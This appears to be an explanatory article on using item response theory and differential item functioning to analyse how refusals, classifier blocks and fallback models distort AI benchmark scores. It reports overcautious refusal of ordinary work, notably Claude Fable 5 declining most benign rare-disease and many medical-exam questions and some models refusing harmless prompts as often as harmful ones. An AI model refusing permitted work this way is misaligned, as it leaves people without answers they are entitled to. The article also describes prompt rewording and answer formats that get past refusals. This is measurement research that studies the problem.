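# Item response theory and differential item functioning caused by refusals in AI benchmark scores

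## Item response models, group differences and refusals

Item response theory (IRT) is a family of statistical models that give the chance that a test-taker passes a question, based on an unobserved quantity such as ability and a few properties of the question. Psychometricians, who study how to measure mental traits, developed it for examinations, and testing organisations have used it to build and score tests such as the GRE and the TOEFL. Researchers now also apply it to AI benchmarks, where the test-takers are language models and each scored question or task is an *item*. Differential item functioning (DIF) is a related idea about fairness between groups. An item shows DIF when groups with equal levels of the ability being measured pass it at different rates. Language models sometimes decline to answer, which is a practical problem for benchmark scores, and both ideas are relevant to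 it.

Take an invented benchmark of six items, ordered from easy to hard, in which items 2 and 3 are simple questions about bacteria.

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Item 6 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Model B | 1 | declined | declined | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Model C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Model A fails the two hardest of six items, while Model B solves those but declines two easy ones. If the scorer counts refusals as failures, both models get four out of six, even though B would suit someone with hard problems and A would suit someone with routine microbiology questions.

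The way refusals are scored can change a model's benchmark results greatly. In June 2026 Vals AI, a company that tests models, ran Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reported that Fable 5 scored 93.18% and ranked second when a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered the questions Fable 5 had refused, but scored 55.56% and ranked 94th when every refusal counted as a failure.

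Models with similar total scores can perform differently on individual tasks, even when no model refuses. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) compares two 70-billion-parameter models, OpenBuddy and Smaug, whose totals differ by seven correct answers on 5,761 reasoning items. One does better on an adjective-order task and the other on a logical deduction task.

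### Kinds of non-answer

Model B's two blanks could have come about in several ways, and each way carries different information about what the model can do.

The model itself may decline a request because it was trained to turn down requests of that kind. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*, describe this as declining a harmful or disallowed request for safety reasons even when the model is capable of complying. A separate program, a safety classifier, may also block the request. According to Anthropic's developer guide, *Refusals and fallback*, a blocked request returns a normal response with the stop reason "refusal" and, usually, a category such as "cyber" or "bio". Harmless work in these fields can also trigger a block, according to the guide. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026), in *Classifier fallback and billing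 for Claude Fable 5*, distinguish a classifier block from a refusal by the model, though both produce the same stop reason. For scoring, both count as refusals because each results from a policy. When a block comes before any output, the record contains no evidence of whether the model could have answered.

In a *fallback*, a second and usually weaker model answers in place of the one that refused. Fallback is on by default in Anthropic's Claude apps, but developers who use the programming interface must configure it. A field in the response identifies the model that answered, and an evaluator who does not read it will attribute the second model's answer to the first.

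*Abstention* has a different cause from refusal. Lim and colleagues use the word for cases where a model lacks a sufficient basis for a reliable answer, for instance because evidence is missing or the question rests on a false premise. *AbstentionBench* (2025) uses a wider definition that includes answers hedged with caveats or expressions of uncertainty. On an ordinary answerable item, an abstention is evidence about capability, much as a wrong answer is, whereas a refusal is evidence about willingness, which is how likely the model is to answer items that could draw a refusal. The wording of a reply does not always show which one occurred. For example, "I can't provide information on that" could be either.

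### The response matrix and the item curve

IRT starts from a *response matrix* like the table above, with one row per model, one column per item, and in the simplest case a 1 for a pass and a 0 for anything else. Software uses the matrix to estimate a number θ (theta) for each model and one or more numbers for each item. θ is the *latent trait*, which nobody observes directly. Its scale is arbitrary, so analysts commonly set the average to 0 and the standard deviation to 1. A θ of 1 then means one standard deviation above the average of the models in the matrix, and the same model would get a higher θ if the other models were weaker.

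Each item has an *item characteristic curve*, which shows how the chance of a pass changes with θ. Most IRT models give this curve a stretched S shape, using the logistic function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−x</sup>). The four standard logistic models differ in how many numbers they use to describe an item.

| Version | Chance that model *i* passes item *j* | New parameter |
|---|---|---|
| 1PL | σ(θ<sub>i</sub> − b<sub>j</sub>) | b, difficulty |
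| 2PL | σ(a<sub>j</sub>(θ<sub>i</sub> − b<sub>j</sub>)) | a, discrimination |
| 3PL | c<sub>j</sub> + (1 − c<sub>j</sub>) σ(a<sub>j</sub>(θ<sub>i</sub> − b<sub>j</sub>)) | c, floor |
| 4PL | c<sub>j</sub> + (d<sub>j</sub> − c<sub>j</sub>) σ(a<sub>j</sub>(θ<sub>i</sub> − b<sub>j</sub>)) | d, ceiling |

Difficulty *b* is on the same scale as θ. In the 1PL and 2PL models, it is the ability at which the chance of a pass is one half. Discrimination *a* sets how steeply the curve rises, and in the 2PL the slope at θ = *b* is *a*/4. An item with a large *a* separates AI models just below its difficulty from those just above it, but an item with *a* near zero barely distinguishes between models at all. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) gives examples from MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, using a simpler index, the correlation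 between passing an item and the score on all the others. One item had a correlation of 0.84. Two others had correlations near zero or negative, and some models that did well on the rest of the benchmark did worse on those two.

The floor *c* accounts for guessing. With four answer options, *c* would be about 0.25, and the chance of passing at θ = b would then be 0.625, midway between the floor and 1. The ceiling *d* is below 1 when even very able test-takers sometimes miss the item.

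In the 2PL model, if an easy item has b = −1 and a = 1.5, and a model has θ = 1, then a(θ − b) = 1.5 × 2 = 3. Since e<sup>−3</sup> is about 0.050, the chance of a pass is 1/1.050, or about 0.95. The chance of a failure is about 0.047, and the chance of failing two such items is 0.047 squared, or roughly 1 in 445. If model B has that ability and items 2 and 3 have those parameters, its row is very unusual.

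The estimate of θ does not correct for the oddity. In the 2PL, the best-fitting θ for a model solves

Σ<sub>j</sub> a<sub>j</sub> (u<sub>ij</sub> − P<sub>j</sub>(θ)) = 0,

where u<sub>ij</sub> is the recorded 1 or 0 and P<sub>j</sub>(θ) is the chance from the item's curve. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, derive an equation of this form for benchmark data. Once the item parameters are known and every model has taken every item, θ depends only on the passes added up with their discriminations as weights. Two models with equal totals can still get different values of θ if they missed items of different discrimination. But if all six items in the example discriminate equally, A and B get exactly the same θ. The trace of the refusals lies in the misfit between B's row and the curves, and an evaluator has to go looking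 for it there.

### Assumptions

The standard item response models assume a *single dimension*, meaning that one θ per AI model accounts for everything systematic in its row. Refusals can violate this assumption because willingness to answer can vary separately from capability. Multidimensional item response models relax it.

They also assume *monotonicity*, meaning that more ability never lowers the chance of a pass. Refusals can violate this assumption too. According to Anthropic's guide, the company sets each model's safeguards in line with its capability. If stronger models have stricter safeguards, pass rates on flagged items may fall as ability rises.

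*Local independence* is the assumption that, among models with the same θ, passing one item does not change the chance of passing another. Several questions about one reading passage tend to violate it, since a test-taker who misreads the passage gets them all wrong. A classifier that blocks a whole topic has a similar effect, because a model that fails one virology item will probably fail the next, whatever its θ. The figure of 1 in 445 came from multiplying two probabilities, which is valid only under local independence.

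Item response models also assume that test-takers are independent of one another, a routine assumption for human examinees. But many language models descend from the same base model and share its mistakes. Takayama and Shimizu point out that querying one model repeatedly does not create new respondents, so a matrix with thousands of items and a few dozen distinct models gives imprecise estimates of the item parameters.

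### IRT in AI evaluation

Lalor, Wu and Yu (2016), in *Building an Evaluation Scale using Item Response Theory*, introduced the method to natural language processing. They took 180 pairs of sentences from a dataset that asks whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither, and collected nearly a thousand human labels for each pair. After fitting IRT models they kept 124 pairs and dropped the rest, including some with nearly flat curves and one whose curve did not rise steadily with ability. They then scored a neural network on the scale they had built from the human labels. It labelled 96.5% of the easier "implies" pairs correctly, but its θ was −0.13, slightly below the average person's, because people found those pairs easy too. It labelled only 78.9% of the harder "contradicts" pairs correctly, but its θ there was 1.78, higher than that of 96% of people.

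Later work mostly replaced the human respondents with language models. One current use is adaptive testing, in which the next item depends on the answers so far. In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) fitted 2PL models to the results of 102 language models on six benchmarks. Their procedure then gives a new model whichever remaining item has the highest information, a²P(1 − P), at the model's current estimated θ. Information peaks when difficulty equals ability, so stronger models get harder items. To check validity, they used a model's rank on one benchmark to predict its rank on another that targets the same capability. With ten items per benchmark, the prediction was off by 10.1 places on average, against 20.0 for plain accuracy on ten random items. The method also selects fewer mislabelled questions, with an average of 0.01 in a session of 100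 MMLU items, against 0.75 with random selection.

These experiments followed models during pretraining and left out post-trained ones. Developers usually teach refusal in post-training, so the results don't show how refusals affect an adaptive test. A refusal scored as a wrong answer would lower the running estimate of θ, so the next item would tend to be easier. In a ten-item test, few items would remain to correct the estimate.

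IRT is also used to shorten benchmarks. In *Lost in Benchmarks?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) analysed 41,871 items from 11 benchmarks with an IRT model built on a neural network. They found various shortcomings in measurement quality and used the results to assemble smaller benchmarks that agreed better with human preferences.

IRT also helps find faulty items. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) assumes that a single trait underlies the scores, which implies an expected range for various statistics of each item. Experts then review the items outside that range. Across nine benchmarks, up to 84% of the flagged items proved problematic.

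*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) uses the ceiling *d* of the 4PL to find mislabelled items. The study covers 20,986 items and 114 models, chosen so that no two had closely matching answer patterns. For each item, Land and Bikel fit the curve once with the ceiling fixed at 1 and once with it fixed at 0, then compare how well each version explains the responses. If the zero ceiling fits better, stronger models are less likely to give the official answer, which suggests that the official answer is wrong. Of the 200 most suspicious items, 95% were mislabelled according to labels that GPT-5.4 compiled from the judgments of several strong models. The figure therefore measures agreement with an AI panel more than with human experts.

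Refusals complicate audits of this kind. If the strongest models refuse to answer a valid item and the scorer marks them wrong, the item will show the same falling curve as one with a bad answer key, and an auditor who sees only right-or-wrong scores cannot tell which problem caused the curve.

### Impact and differential item functioning

In the textbook chapter *Differential Item Functioning*, Briggs gives the example of a test item that 62% of men and 48% of women answer correctly. He uses it to show how little one can conclude from a raw gap. The men in the sample may know more of the subject on average. A real difference between groups in the trait being measured is called *impact*, and a sound test should register it. Alternatively, men and women who know the subject equally well may still differ in how often they answer the item correctly, which is differential item functioning (DIF).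 To tell the two apart, an analyst has to match test-takers on ability before comparing the groups.

*Checking Equity*, a tutorial for biology educators, describes a DIF analysis of a Czech medical school admission test in which women did better than men on an item about childhood illnesses. Content experts attributed this to Czech women spending more time with children. The faculty kept the item because doctors need to know about these illnesses. DIF is a statistical finding, and deciding whether an item is unfair requires a separate judgment about what the test is for.

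The tutorial also shows that comparing groups' total scores does not reveal whether a test has DIF. In real data from a test on homeostasis, men's and women's total scores differed, but no items were biased. A simulated test had biased items even though the two groups' total scores had identical distributions.

According to the tutorial, DIF arises when an item also measures a second trait on which the groups differ. With language models, the groups might be models from different developers, or models with and without a safety classifier, and willingness to answer is an obvious candidate for the second trait. The distinction between DIF and impact also applies to language models. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026), an audit of a safety benchmark, notes that overall differences in safety between developers' models are not DIF.

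DIF takes two forms. In *uniform* DIF, one group has the advantage at every level of ability. The item has the same discrimination *a* in both groups but a different difficulty *b*, so one group's curve is a shifted copy of the other's. Stata's *Introduction to differential item functioning* plots an example in which, at ability 0, a member of the *reference* (advantaged) group passes with probability 0.73 and a member of the *focal* (disadvantaged) group with probability 0.50. The gap is constant in log-odds, the scale on which the logistic curve becomes a straight line, but in percentage points it shrinks toward the ends. With a discrimination of 1, the same shift would give probabilities of 0.98 and 0.95 at ability 3.

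In *non-uniform* DIF the gap in log-odds changes with ability, and the curves typically cross. Briggs illustrates this with an item of difficulty 0 whose discrimination is 1.5 in one group and 0.6 in the other. At ability 1 the first group passes with probability 0.82 and the second with 0.65. At ability −1 the probabilities are 0.18 for the first group and 0.35 for the second. Such gaps can largely cancel when averaged over all abilities, and most detection methods are better at finding uniform DIF.

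### Measurement invariance and anchor items

A test has *measurement invariance* when it relates to the trait it measures in the same way in every group. For a 2PL model, this means that each item has the same *a* and the same *b* in all groups, which is to say that no item shows DIF. In *Part 2* of a workshop on the subject, Halpin treats invariance and DIF as the same issue approached differently. Invariance is a hypothesis about the whole test, while DIF analysis is done item by item to decide what to keep, revise or drop.

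Fitting one set of item parameters to a mixed collection of models assumes invariance. Takayama and Shimizu could examine the effect of different test conditions because 22 models appeared on two public leaderboards that both used MMLU. One leaderboard recorded the probability a model gave to the correct option, and the other recorded whether its generated answer was correct. The same models tended to get a higher θ from the second. Much of the difference disappeared when the researchers converted the probabilities into right or wrong answers by taking each model's most probable option, which suggests that the recording method was the main cause.

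The arbitrary scale of θ complicates testing for DIF. Suppose one group of models is truly half a unit more able than another, and an analyst fits each group separately with its average set to 0. The difference in ability then appears in the item difficulty estimates instead. Each item looks half a unit easier for the more able group, so impact looks like DIF on the entire test.

The usual remedy is a set of *anchor items*, which the analyst assumes work identically in both groups. In the 2PL, two anchors are enough to fix the second group's average and spread, and the analyst can then test the remaining items on a common scale. Halpin points out that this is circular, because finding the items with DIF requires already knowing some that are free of it. A common workaround, purification, tests each item with all the others as anchors, removes the flagged ones from the anchor set and tests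 again. Halpin applies it to eight questions about depression, comparing males and females. Both rounds flagged "go to their room and cry" and "feel restless and walk around", on which females were expected to score higher than equally depressed males. Letting those two questions work differently in the two groups changed the estimated gender difference in depression.

Halpin regards every strategy for choosing anchors as flawed. Briggs points out that they all fail when every item on a test is biased against the same group, because nothing inside the test can then distinguish bias from a real difference in ability. An evaluator would have this problem with a benchmark made up entirely of questions about pathogens if one group's classifier covered the whole subject.

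## How refusals produce differential item functioning

The second trait behind DIF is usually one that an item measures by accident. Shealy and Stout (1991), in *A Procedure to Detect Item Bias Present Simultaneously in Several Items*, give the example of a mathematics test whose word problems depend too much on sophisticated written English. A student who speaks English as a second language may fail those problems more often than a native speaker who knows as much mathematics. Shealy and Stout call the ability the test is meant to measure the *target ability*, and anything else that affects the answers a *nuisance determinant*.

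DIF arises when an item depends on the nuisance trait and the groups still differ on that trait after the analyst has matched them on the target ability. Neither condition produces DIF alone. Ackerman and Ma (2024), in *Examining Differential Item Functioning from a Multidimensional IRT Perspective*, trace this account to several earlier papers, including Ackerman (1992) and Shealy and Stout (1993). They illustrate it with an invented ten-item test in which nine items measure mainly one trait and the tenth measures almost only another. When both groups have the same distribution of the two traits, the tenth item shows no DIF, even though it barely measures the target ability.

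In symbols, let θ be the target ability, η (eta) the nuisance trait and P(θ, η) the chance of passing the item. P is the same function for everyone, whichever group they belong to. But an analyst who looks only at θ sees, for each group g, the average over the members who have that θ:

T<sub>g</sub>(θ) = E[P(θ, η) | θ, g].

The item shows DIF wherever T differs between the groups.

The groups' overall averages on η do not determine whether this happens. Suppose that two groups are equally willing to answer on average, but one is two standard deviations more capable. Suppose also that willingness and capability each have a standard deviation of 1 and correlate at 0.4 within each group. A formula from Ackerman and Ma then implies that the more capable group is 0.8 standard deviations less willing at any fixed level of capability. For example, an AI model whose capability is midway between the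 two groups' averages is below average in the more capable group, so its expected willingness is below average too. In the less capable group, a model with the same capability is above average, and so is its expected willingness.

An item can function differently in two groups even if the groups have equal averages and equal spreads on both traits. Ackerman and Ma set the correlation between the traits to 0.2 in one group and 0.8 in the other, and the tenth item's estimated discrimination was 0.18 in the first group and 0.53 in the second. Something similar could happen with language models if one developer tightens its safeguards as its models improve, as Anthropic says it does, and another does not.

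There is evidence for both conditions if the nuisance trait is willingness to answer. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) audited 21 open-weight models on four safety benchmarks and found that refusal tendencies are stable within model families across generations and sizes. Llama models refused more harmless prompts, while DeepSeek and Qwen models complied with more harmful ones. Groups of models from different developers therefore probably differ in willingness to answer.

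The same happens on ordinary knowledge tests. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Fable 5, two older Claude models and GPT-5 on eight biomedical benchmarks. Fable 5 refused between 8.0% and 99.4% of the questions, depending on the benchmark. On the text benchmarks, none of the other three models refused more than 0.4%. Some items also depended much more than others on the model's willingness to answer. On MedQA, which has questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, 92.3% of the questions that Fable 5 refused came from the basic-science stage of the exam, compared with 45.1% of those it answered.

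### The gate model

To pass an item that could draw a refusal, an AI model has to answer, and the answer has to be right. Let w be the chance that it answers. If it does, suppose that the 2PL curve gives its chance of being right. If it refuses, the scorer records a 0. Adding the two possibilities gives

P(correct) = w × σ(a(θ − b)) + (1 − w) × 0 = w × σ(a(θ − b)).

This can be called a *gate model*, because capability affects the score only if the AI model is willing to answer. It assumes that, for a given θ and item, a refusal carries no information about whether the answer would have been right. The assumption would fail if an AI model mostly declined when it was unsure, but then some of its apparent refusals would really be abstentions.

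The group curve has the same form, because averaging over the AI models that share a value of θ leaves σ(a(θ − b)) unchanged and replaces w with the group's average chance of answering at that θ. An average of 0.6 may mean that every model at that θ answers 60% of the time, or that 60% of them always answer and the rest never do.

Models in group A always answer an item with a = 1 and b = 0 (w = 1.0), while models in group B answer it 60% of the time (w = 0.6).

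| Capability θ | Group A passes | Group B passes | Gap | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 1.8 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.35 | 6.6 |

The odds ratio is group A's odds of passing divided by group B's. If p is the chance that a model is correct when it answers, the ratio equals (1 − wp) / (w(1 − p)). The ratio is close to 1/w, or about 1.7 here, for very weak models, and it grows without limit as p approaches 1. The DIF is therefore non-uniform, and group B's disadvantage is largest among the most capable models. The curves never cross, because group B has lower odds of passing at every level of capability.

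A refusal lowers a model's score only if the model would otherwise have passed the item. A weak model would have failed most of the items it refuses, so refusing them hardly changes its score, while a strong model loses a near-certain pass with each refusal. For the same reason, at a given capability and refusal rate, refusals lower scores more on easy items than on hard ones.

When w is constant, the gate model is the 4PL model from the table of standard IRT models, with a floor of zero and a ceiling of w. A 2PL model has no ceiling parameter, so if an analyst fits one instead, the refusals affect the estimates of difficulty and discrimination. Group B's curve reaches one half at θ = 1.6 and group A's at θ = 0, so the item looks much harder for group B than it is. If w were below 0.5, group B's curve would never reach one half.

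Rapid guessing by human examinees can have a similar effect to refusals. When a test does not matter to them, some people answer questions too fast to have read them. *Can Differential Rapid-Guessing Behavior Lead to Differential Item Functioning?* (DeMars and Wise, 2010) simulated two groups with identical item parameters, but only one group guessed rapidly. The items that a standard DIF test flagged were easy and discriminating, with high rates of rapid guessing. The gate model predicts that refusals have their largest effect on the same kind of item. The parallel is imperfect because a rapid guess is sometimes right.

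The MedQA results of Okonkwo and colleagues show the same concentration on easy items. Fable 5 missed 258 of the 1,273 questions when refusals counted as misses, and 222 of those were refusals. The other three models all answered 215 of the 258 correctly. MedXpertQA is a harder set of specialist questions, on which the other models scored between 50% and 55%. Only 13.0% of the questions Fable 5 missed there were ones that the other three all got right. Fable 5 probably missed many of the MedXpertQA questions because they were hard.

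When refusals count as failures, Fable 5 scored 79.7% on MedQA, the lowest of the four models. On the questions it answered, it scored 96.6%, slightly above GPT-5's 96.0% on the full set. These two percentages cover different questions, and Fable 5's refusals were far from a random sample, so the comparison is weaker than it looks. Still, the 96.6% makes low medical knowledge an unlikely explanation for the 79.7%.

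### Why capability does not make up for a block

The most common IRT model with two traits uses a weighted sum of them. In a simplified form of Ackerman and Ma's version, the chance of a pass is σ(a<sub>1</sub>θ + a<sub>2</sub>η + d), where d sets how easy the item is. Psychometricians call this model *compensatory*, because a high value on one trait can make up for a low value on the other. With a<sub>1</sub> = a<sub>2</sub> = 1 and d = 0, a test-taker with θ = 2 and η = −2 has a one-half chance of passing, the same as a test-taker with 0 on both traits.

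If η is willingness, an additive model implies that a sufficiently capable AI model will pass items it is very unwilling to answer. Suppose group B's lower willingness reduces its log-odds of passing by 0.85, which makes the additive model agree with the gate model at θ = 0. Group B's pass rate at θ = 2 is then 0.76 under the additive model and 0.53 under the gate model. At θ = 4, the rates are 0.96 and 0.59. Under the additive model, the odds ratio between the groups is 2.3 at every θ, so the DIF is uniform, but the gap in percentage points nearly disappears among the most capable AI models.

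This is implausible when a classifier blocks the request before the model has produced anything, because the model's knowledge then can't affect the result. The clearest example is RareBench, where a model receives a list of symptoms and has to name the ten most likely rare diseases. Fable 5 refused 1,115 of the 1,122 cases, returning no text each time. It put the right disease first in 0.36% of cases, against 20.9% to 27.7% for the other models. Okonkwo and colleagues then removed the clinical role-play from the prompt and tried the refused cases again. Fable 5 answered 104 of them and put the right disease first in 39.4% of those. The 104 cases may have been easier than average, so this figure doesn't estimate its score on the whole benchmark, but a model with almost no diagnostic ability would be unlikely to reach it.

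A block can also come after the model has worked through the question. Of Fable 5's 305 refusals on the text version of MedXpertQA, 266 were empty and the other 39 contained substantial clinical reasoning. The scorer recorded all 305 as refusals.

An additive model is more plausible for milder reluctance. An AI model that answers a sensitive question vaguely may still earn the mark if it knows the subject well enough to make the right answer clear. Capability could also affect w, for instance if stronger models are better at recognising that an alarming question is harmless. The gate model can allow for this by letting w vary with θ, although the pass rate still cannot exceed w. The value of w for a topic can also lie between 0 and 1. RareBench includes three cases of Marfan syndrome from the same source, and Fable 5 answered two of them and refused one.

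### When a group refuses every item at the same rate

The examples so far assume that refusals affect only some items, so the others can be used to estimate each group's ability. If group B instead answers every item on the benchmark with probability 0.6, no unaffected items remain to serve as anchors, and its refusals are mistaken for lower ability.

If every item has a = 1 and b = 0, a group B model with θ = 2 passes each item 53% of the time, and so does a group A model with θ = 0.11. Pass rates alone therefore can't distinguish the group B model's refusals from lower ability. An analyst who matches models on total score will compare these two, find equal pass rates on every item, and report no DIF.

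When a test mixes easy and hard items, the refusals leave some trace, but it is misleading. Suppose half the items have b = −2 and half have b = 2. The group B model with θ = 2 passes 59% of the easy items and 30% of the hard ones. A group A model with the same expected total has θ of about −0.5 and passes 81% of the easy items and 7% of the hard ones. Matching on total score therefore makes the easy items look unfair to group B and the hard items look unfair to group A, although refusals lowered group B's pass rate on both. Under the additive model even this trace can disappear, because when all the items discriminate equally, subtracting the same amount from the log-odds of every item is equivalent to lowering θ.

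Shealy and Stout call the items that measure only the target ability the *valid subtest*, and these items serve the same purpose as anchor items. They say that identifying these items is extremely difficult and must rest mainly on expert opinion or on data at least partly from outside the test. For a benchmark of questions about pathogens, the outside data might be the same models' results in a subject that no classifier covers, but these would help only if ability in that subject tracked ability in biology. A record of which items each model refused would be more direct evidence.

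Refusals can also be too thinly spread to detect item by item. If a model that would otherwise pass 90 of 100 items refuses 3% of the time on each of them, it loses about three passes, but no single item's pass rate falls by more than three percentage points. Shealy and Stout designed their procedure to test several items at once partly because small biases like these can add up to a large one across the test. Chalmers (2016) points out in *A Differential Response Functioning Framework for Understanding Item, Bundle, and Test Bias* that DIF in different items can also cancel, leaving the total score fair. Such cancellation is unlikely when refusals cause the DIF in a capability score. As long as the scorer counts refusals as failures, each one lowers the score or leaves it unchanged, so cancellation would require the other group to refuse about as much on other items.

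### Scoring rules that reward refusal or ignorance

The analysis so far assumes that a correct answer earns credit. Safety benchmarks often use a different scoring rule, which changes the effect of a refusal. The last column gives pass rates for groups A and B at θ = 2 on the item with a = 1 and b = 0.

| What earns the mark | Chance of a pass | As capability rises | As willingness rises | A and B at θ = 2 |
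|---|---|---|---|---|
| A correct answer | wσ(a(θ − b)) | rises | rises | 0.88 and 0.53 |
| A refusal | 1 − w | unchanged | falls | 0.00 and 0.40 |
| No correct answer to a dangerous question | 1 − wσ(a(θ − b)) | falls | falls | 0.12 and 0.47 |

HarmBench, a set of requests for harmful behaviour, is close to the second rule, since a model passes by refusing. Its items measure willingness with the sign reversed. If an analyst fits an IRT model to the results, θ becomes a tendency to refuse, so matching models on θ, as Stewart and colleagues do in their audit, matches them on that tendency. A difference in willingness between two developers' models causes DIF on MedQA but is impact on HarmBench, because willingness is the trait HarmBench is meant to measure. Capability can then become the nuisance trait. Stewart and colleagues observe that whether a model reproduces copyrighted text on request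 depends mostly on what it memorised in training, so a model can pass such an item without judging the request harmful.

A high score for refusing is weak evidence that a model distinguishes harmful prompts from harmless ones. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested models on biological research prompts and compared their refusal rates with Youden's J, which here is the share of harmful prompts refused minus the share of harmless prompts refused. Kimi K2.6 had the highest refusal rate but a J near zero, so it refused harmless prompts almost as often as harmful ones. Grok 4.20 refused roughly half as often as Claude Opus 4.7 and had a higher J. A benchmark with only harmful prompts cannot detect indiscriminate refusal, because a model that refuses everything gets full marks.

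The third rule applies when evaluators count ignorance of dangerous subjects as safety. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) consists of 3,668 multiple-choice questions that test hazardous knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova et al., 2026) reports that evaluators who derive a safety score from WMDP usually use either accuracy or its complement, the share of questions the model did not get right. With the complement, the pass rate falls as capability rises. A group A model's chance of passing the example item drops from 0.88 at θ = −2 to 0.12 at θ = 2. If θ is still meant to represent capability, the item violates the monotonicity assumption.

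The complement also gives the same credit for refusing as for not knowing. The group B model with θ = 2 and a group A model with θ = 0.11 both pass 47% of the time, the first because it often refuses and the second because it often gets the answer wrong. If someone bypassed the safeguards, the first model would be much more dangerous than the second.

How much refusals contribute to a WMDP score depends on the format and the model. Epifantsev and colleagues gave the questions to two small open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, once as written and once with the answer options removed. The models refused a substantial number of the open-ended questions. With the options present, they almost never refused, and they were about as accurate on questions they refused in open-ended form as on questions they never refused. For these models, w is therefore close to 1 on the standard test, and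 the complement of the score mostly measures lack of capability. This may not hold for every model, since Fable 5 refused 17.4% of MedQA even with multiple-choice options.

### Whether refusal DIF is bias

Willingness is a nuisance trait only if the score is meant to measure something else. When a score is meant to show what a model can do, refusal DIF is bias, because equally capable groups get different results. The error is most serious when evaluators use the score to judge how much harm a model could do without its safeguards, because counting refusals as wrong answers makes the model look less dangerous than it is.

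A buyer may care more about the answers the service delivers. If a clinic sends Fable 5 questions like those in MedQA, and the model refuses 17.4% of them, the clinic goes without those answers even if the model knows them. For this buyer, the score should reflect willingness to answer as well as capability, and removing the refused items would overstate the model's usefulness. Those items would still show DIF if the analyst matched the models on capability, but the DIF would reflect a real shortcoming. The Czech medical school made a similar judgment when it kept its item on childhood illnesses.

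Shealy and Stout note that analysts can use their procedure just to compare test-takers who are alike on the matching items, without making any claim about bias. Stewart and colleagues point out that a DIF flag also does not show why the groups differ. Equally capable groups could differ on an item because one had seen the question in training.

Even a score for the service does not have to treat a refusal as a wrong answer. In medicine, a confident mistake can do more harm than no answer, and Okonkwo and colleagues argue that the two are different failures. The response a user receives also depends on how the developer set up the product. Fable 5 was listed as the model in all 1,945 refusals that Okonkwo and colleagues logged, so their raw scores describe a service without a fallback. In an app with a fallback, a weaker model would answer the refused questions, and the score for that service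 would have to include its answers.

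## Recording and scoring refusals before fitting a model

A clinic, a safety researcher and a leaderboard operator may each want a different score from the same test run. All of these scores can be computed later only if the evaluator records more than a 1 or a 0 for each item.

### What to log

Before scoring anything, Okonkwo and colleagues saved the response text, the stop reason, the model name that the provider reported, the token counts and any error message for every call. An evaluator can use such a log to give each response one of six codes.

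| Code | What happened | What it is evidence of |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The tested model gave the right answer | Capability |
| Wrong | The tested model gave a wrong answer | Capability |
| Refused | The model or a classifier declined because of a policy | Willingness |
| Abstained | The model did not know or was unsure | Capability |
| Fallback | The tested model refused and a backup answered | The tested model's willingness and the backup's capability |
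| Unparsed | A response arrived, but the scoring program found no answer in it | Unclear until someone reads it |

The fallback code needs a second entry for whether the backup's answer was right. Unparsed responses need their own code because a scoring program can easily mistake them for refusals. GPT-5 refused none of the 1,122 RareBench cases, but Okonkwo and colleagues could score only 1,079 of its responses. Treating every missing answer as a refusal would have given GPT-5 a refusal rate of 3.8%.

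The log should also include the harness, which is the software that lets a model run commands and use tools. LatchBio, a company that makes software for biologists, ran Claude Fable 5.1 on its biology benchmarks in September 2026. On SpatialBench-Verified, the model refused 49.3% of the time in a harness called Pi and 16.8% of the time in Claude Code. An evaluator can't correct for this with a fixed adjustment, because Claude Opus 5 refused more often in Claude Code than in Pi on every benchmark outside biosecurity.

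Token counts help show when a refusal happened. Most refusals on LatchBio's biosecurity benchmarks were nearly instantaneous, which suggests that a classifier blocked the request itself. On the other benchmarks, most refusals came after the model had started its analysis. The median for these later refusals was about 1,900 output tokens and four shell commands, so the log may hold some evidence of capability even though the task has no final answer.

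An evaluator who tries several prompts also needs to record which prompt produced each outcome. In the RareBench rerun without the clinical role-play, Fable 5 still refused 1,011 of the 1,115 cases it had refused before. Okonkwo and colleagues also report refusal rates for the four collections of cases that make up RareBench, and attribute these rates to the original prompt:

| Collection | Cases | Reported refusal rate | Implied refusals |
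|---|---|---|---|
| RAMEDIS | 624 | 99.7% | 622 |
| LIRICAL | 369 | 85.4% | 315 |
| HMS | 82 | 48.8% | 40 |
| MME | 40 | 85.0% | 34 |
| Total | 1,115 | | 1,011 |

The totals match the neutral rerun, so the rates almost certainly come from there. Fable 5 refused all but seven cases in the whole original run. Even if all seven came from HMS, it refused 82 of the 89 HMS cases, or 92%. This contradicts Okonkwo and colleagues' conclusion that the original prompt let through many of the HMS cases, which are mostly autoimmune diseases in adults, while it blocked nearly all the inherited metabolic diseases in RAMEDIS. The diseases did differ in how often Fable 5 stopped refusing when the prompt changed.

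### Detecting refusals

The stop reason is the most direct evidence of a refusal because it comes from the provider's system, so nobody has to interpret the text. But it does not reveal every refusal. An open-weight model on the evaluator's own computer has no provider to report a block, and a model may decline in an ordinary paragraph that ends like any other reply. Fallback can also hide a refusal, because the evaluator still receives a complete answer from a backup model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Code recorded the switch to a backup in a separate log event, not in the answer, so evaluators had to search the logs to find out which model had done the work.

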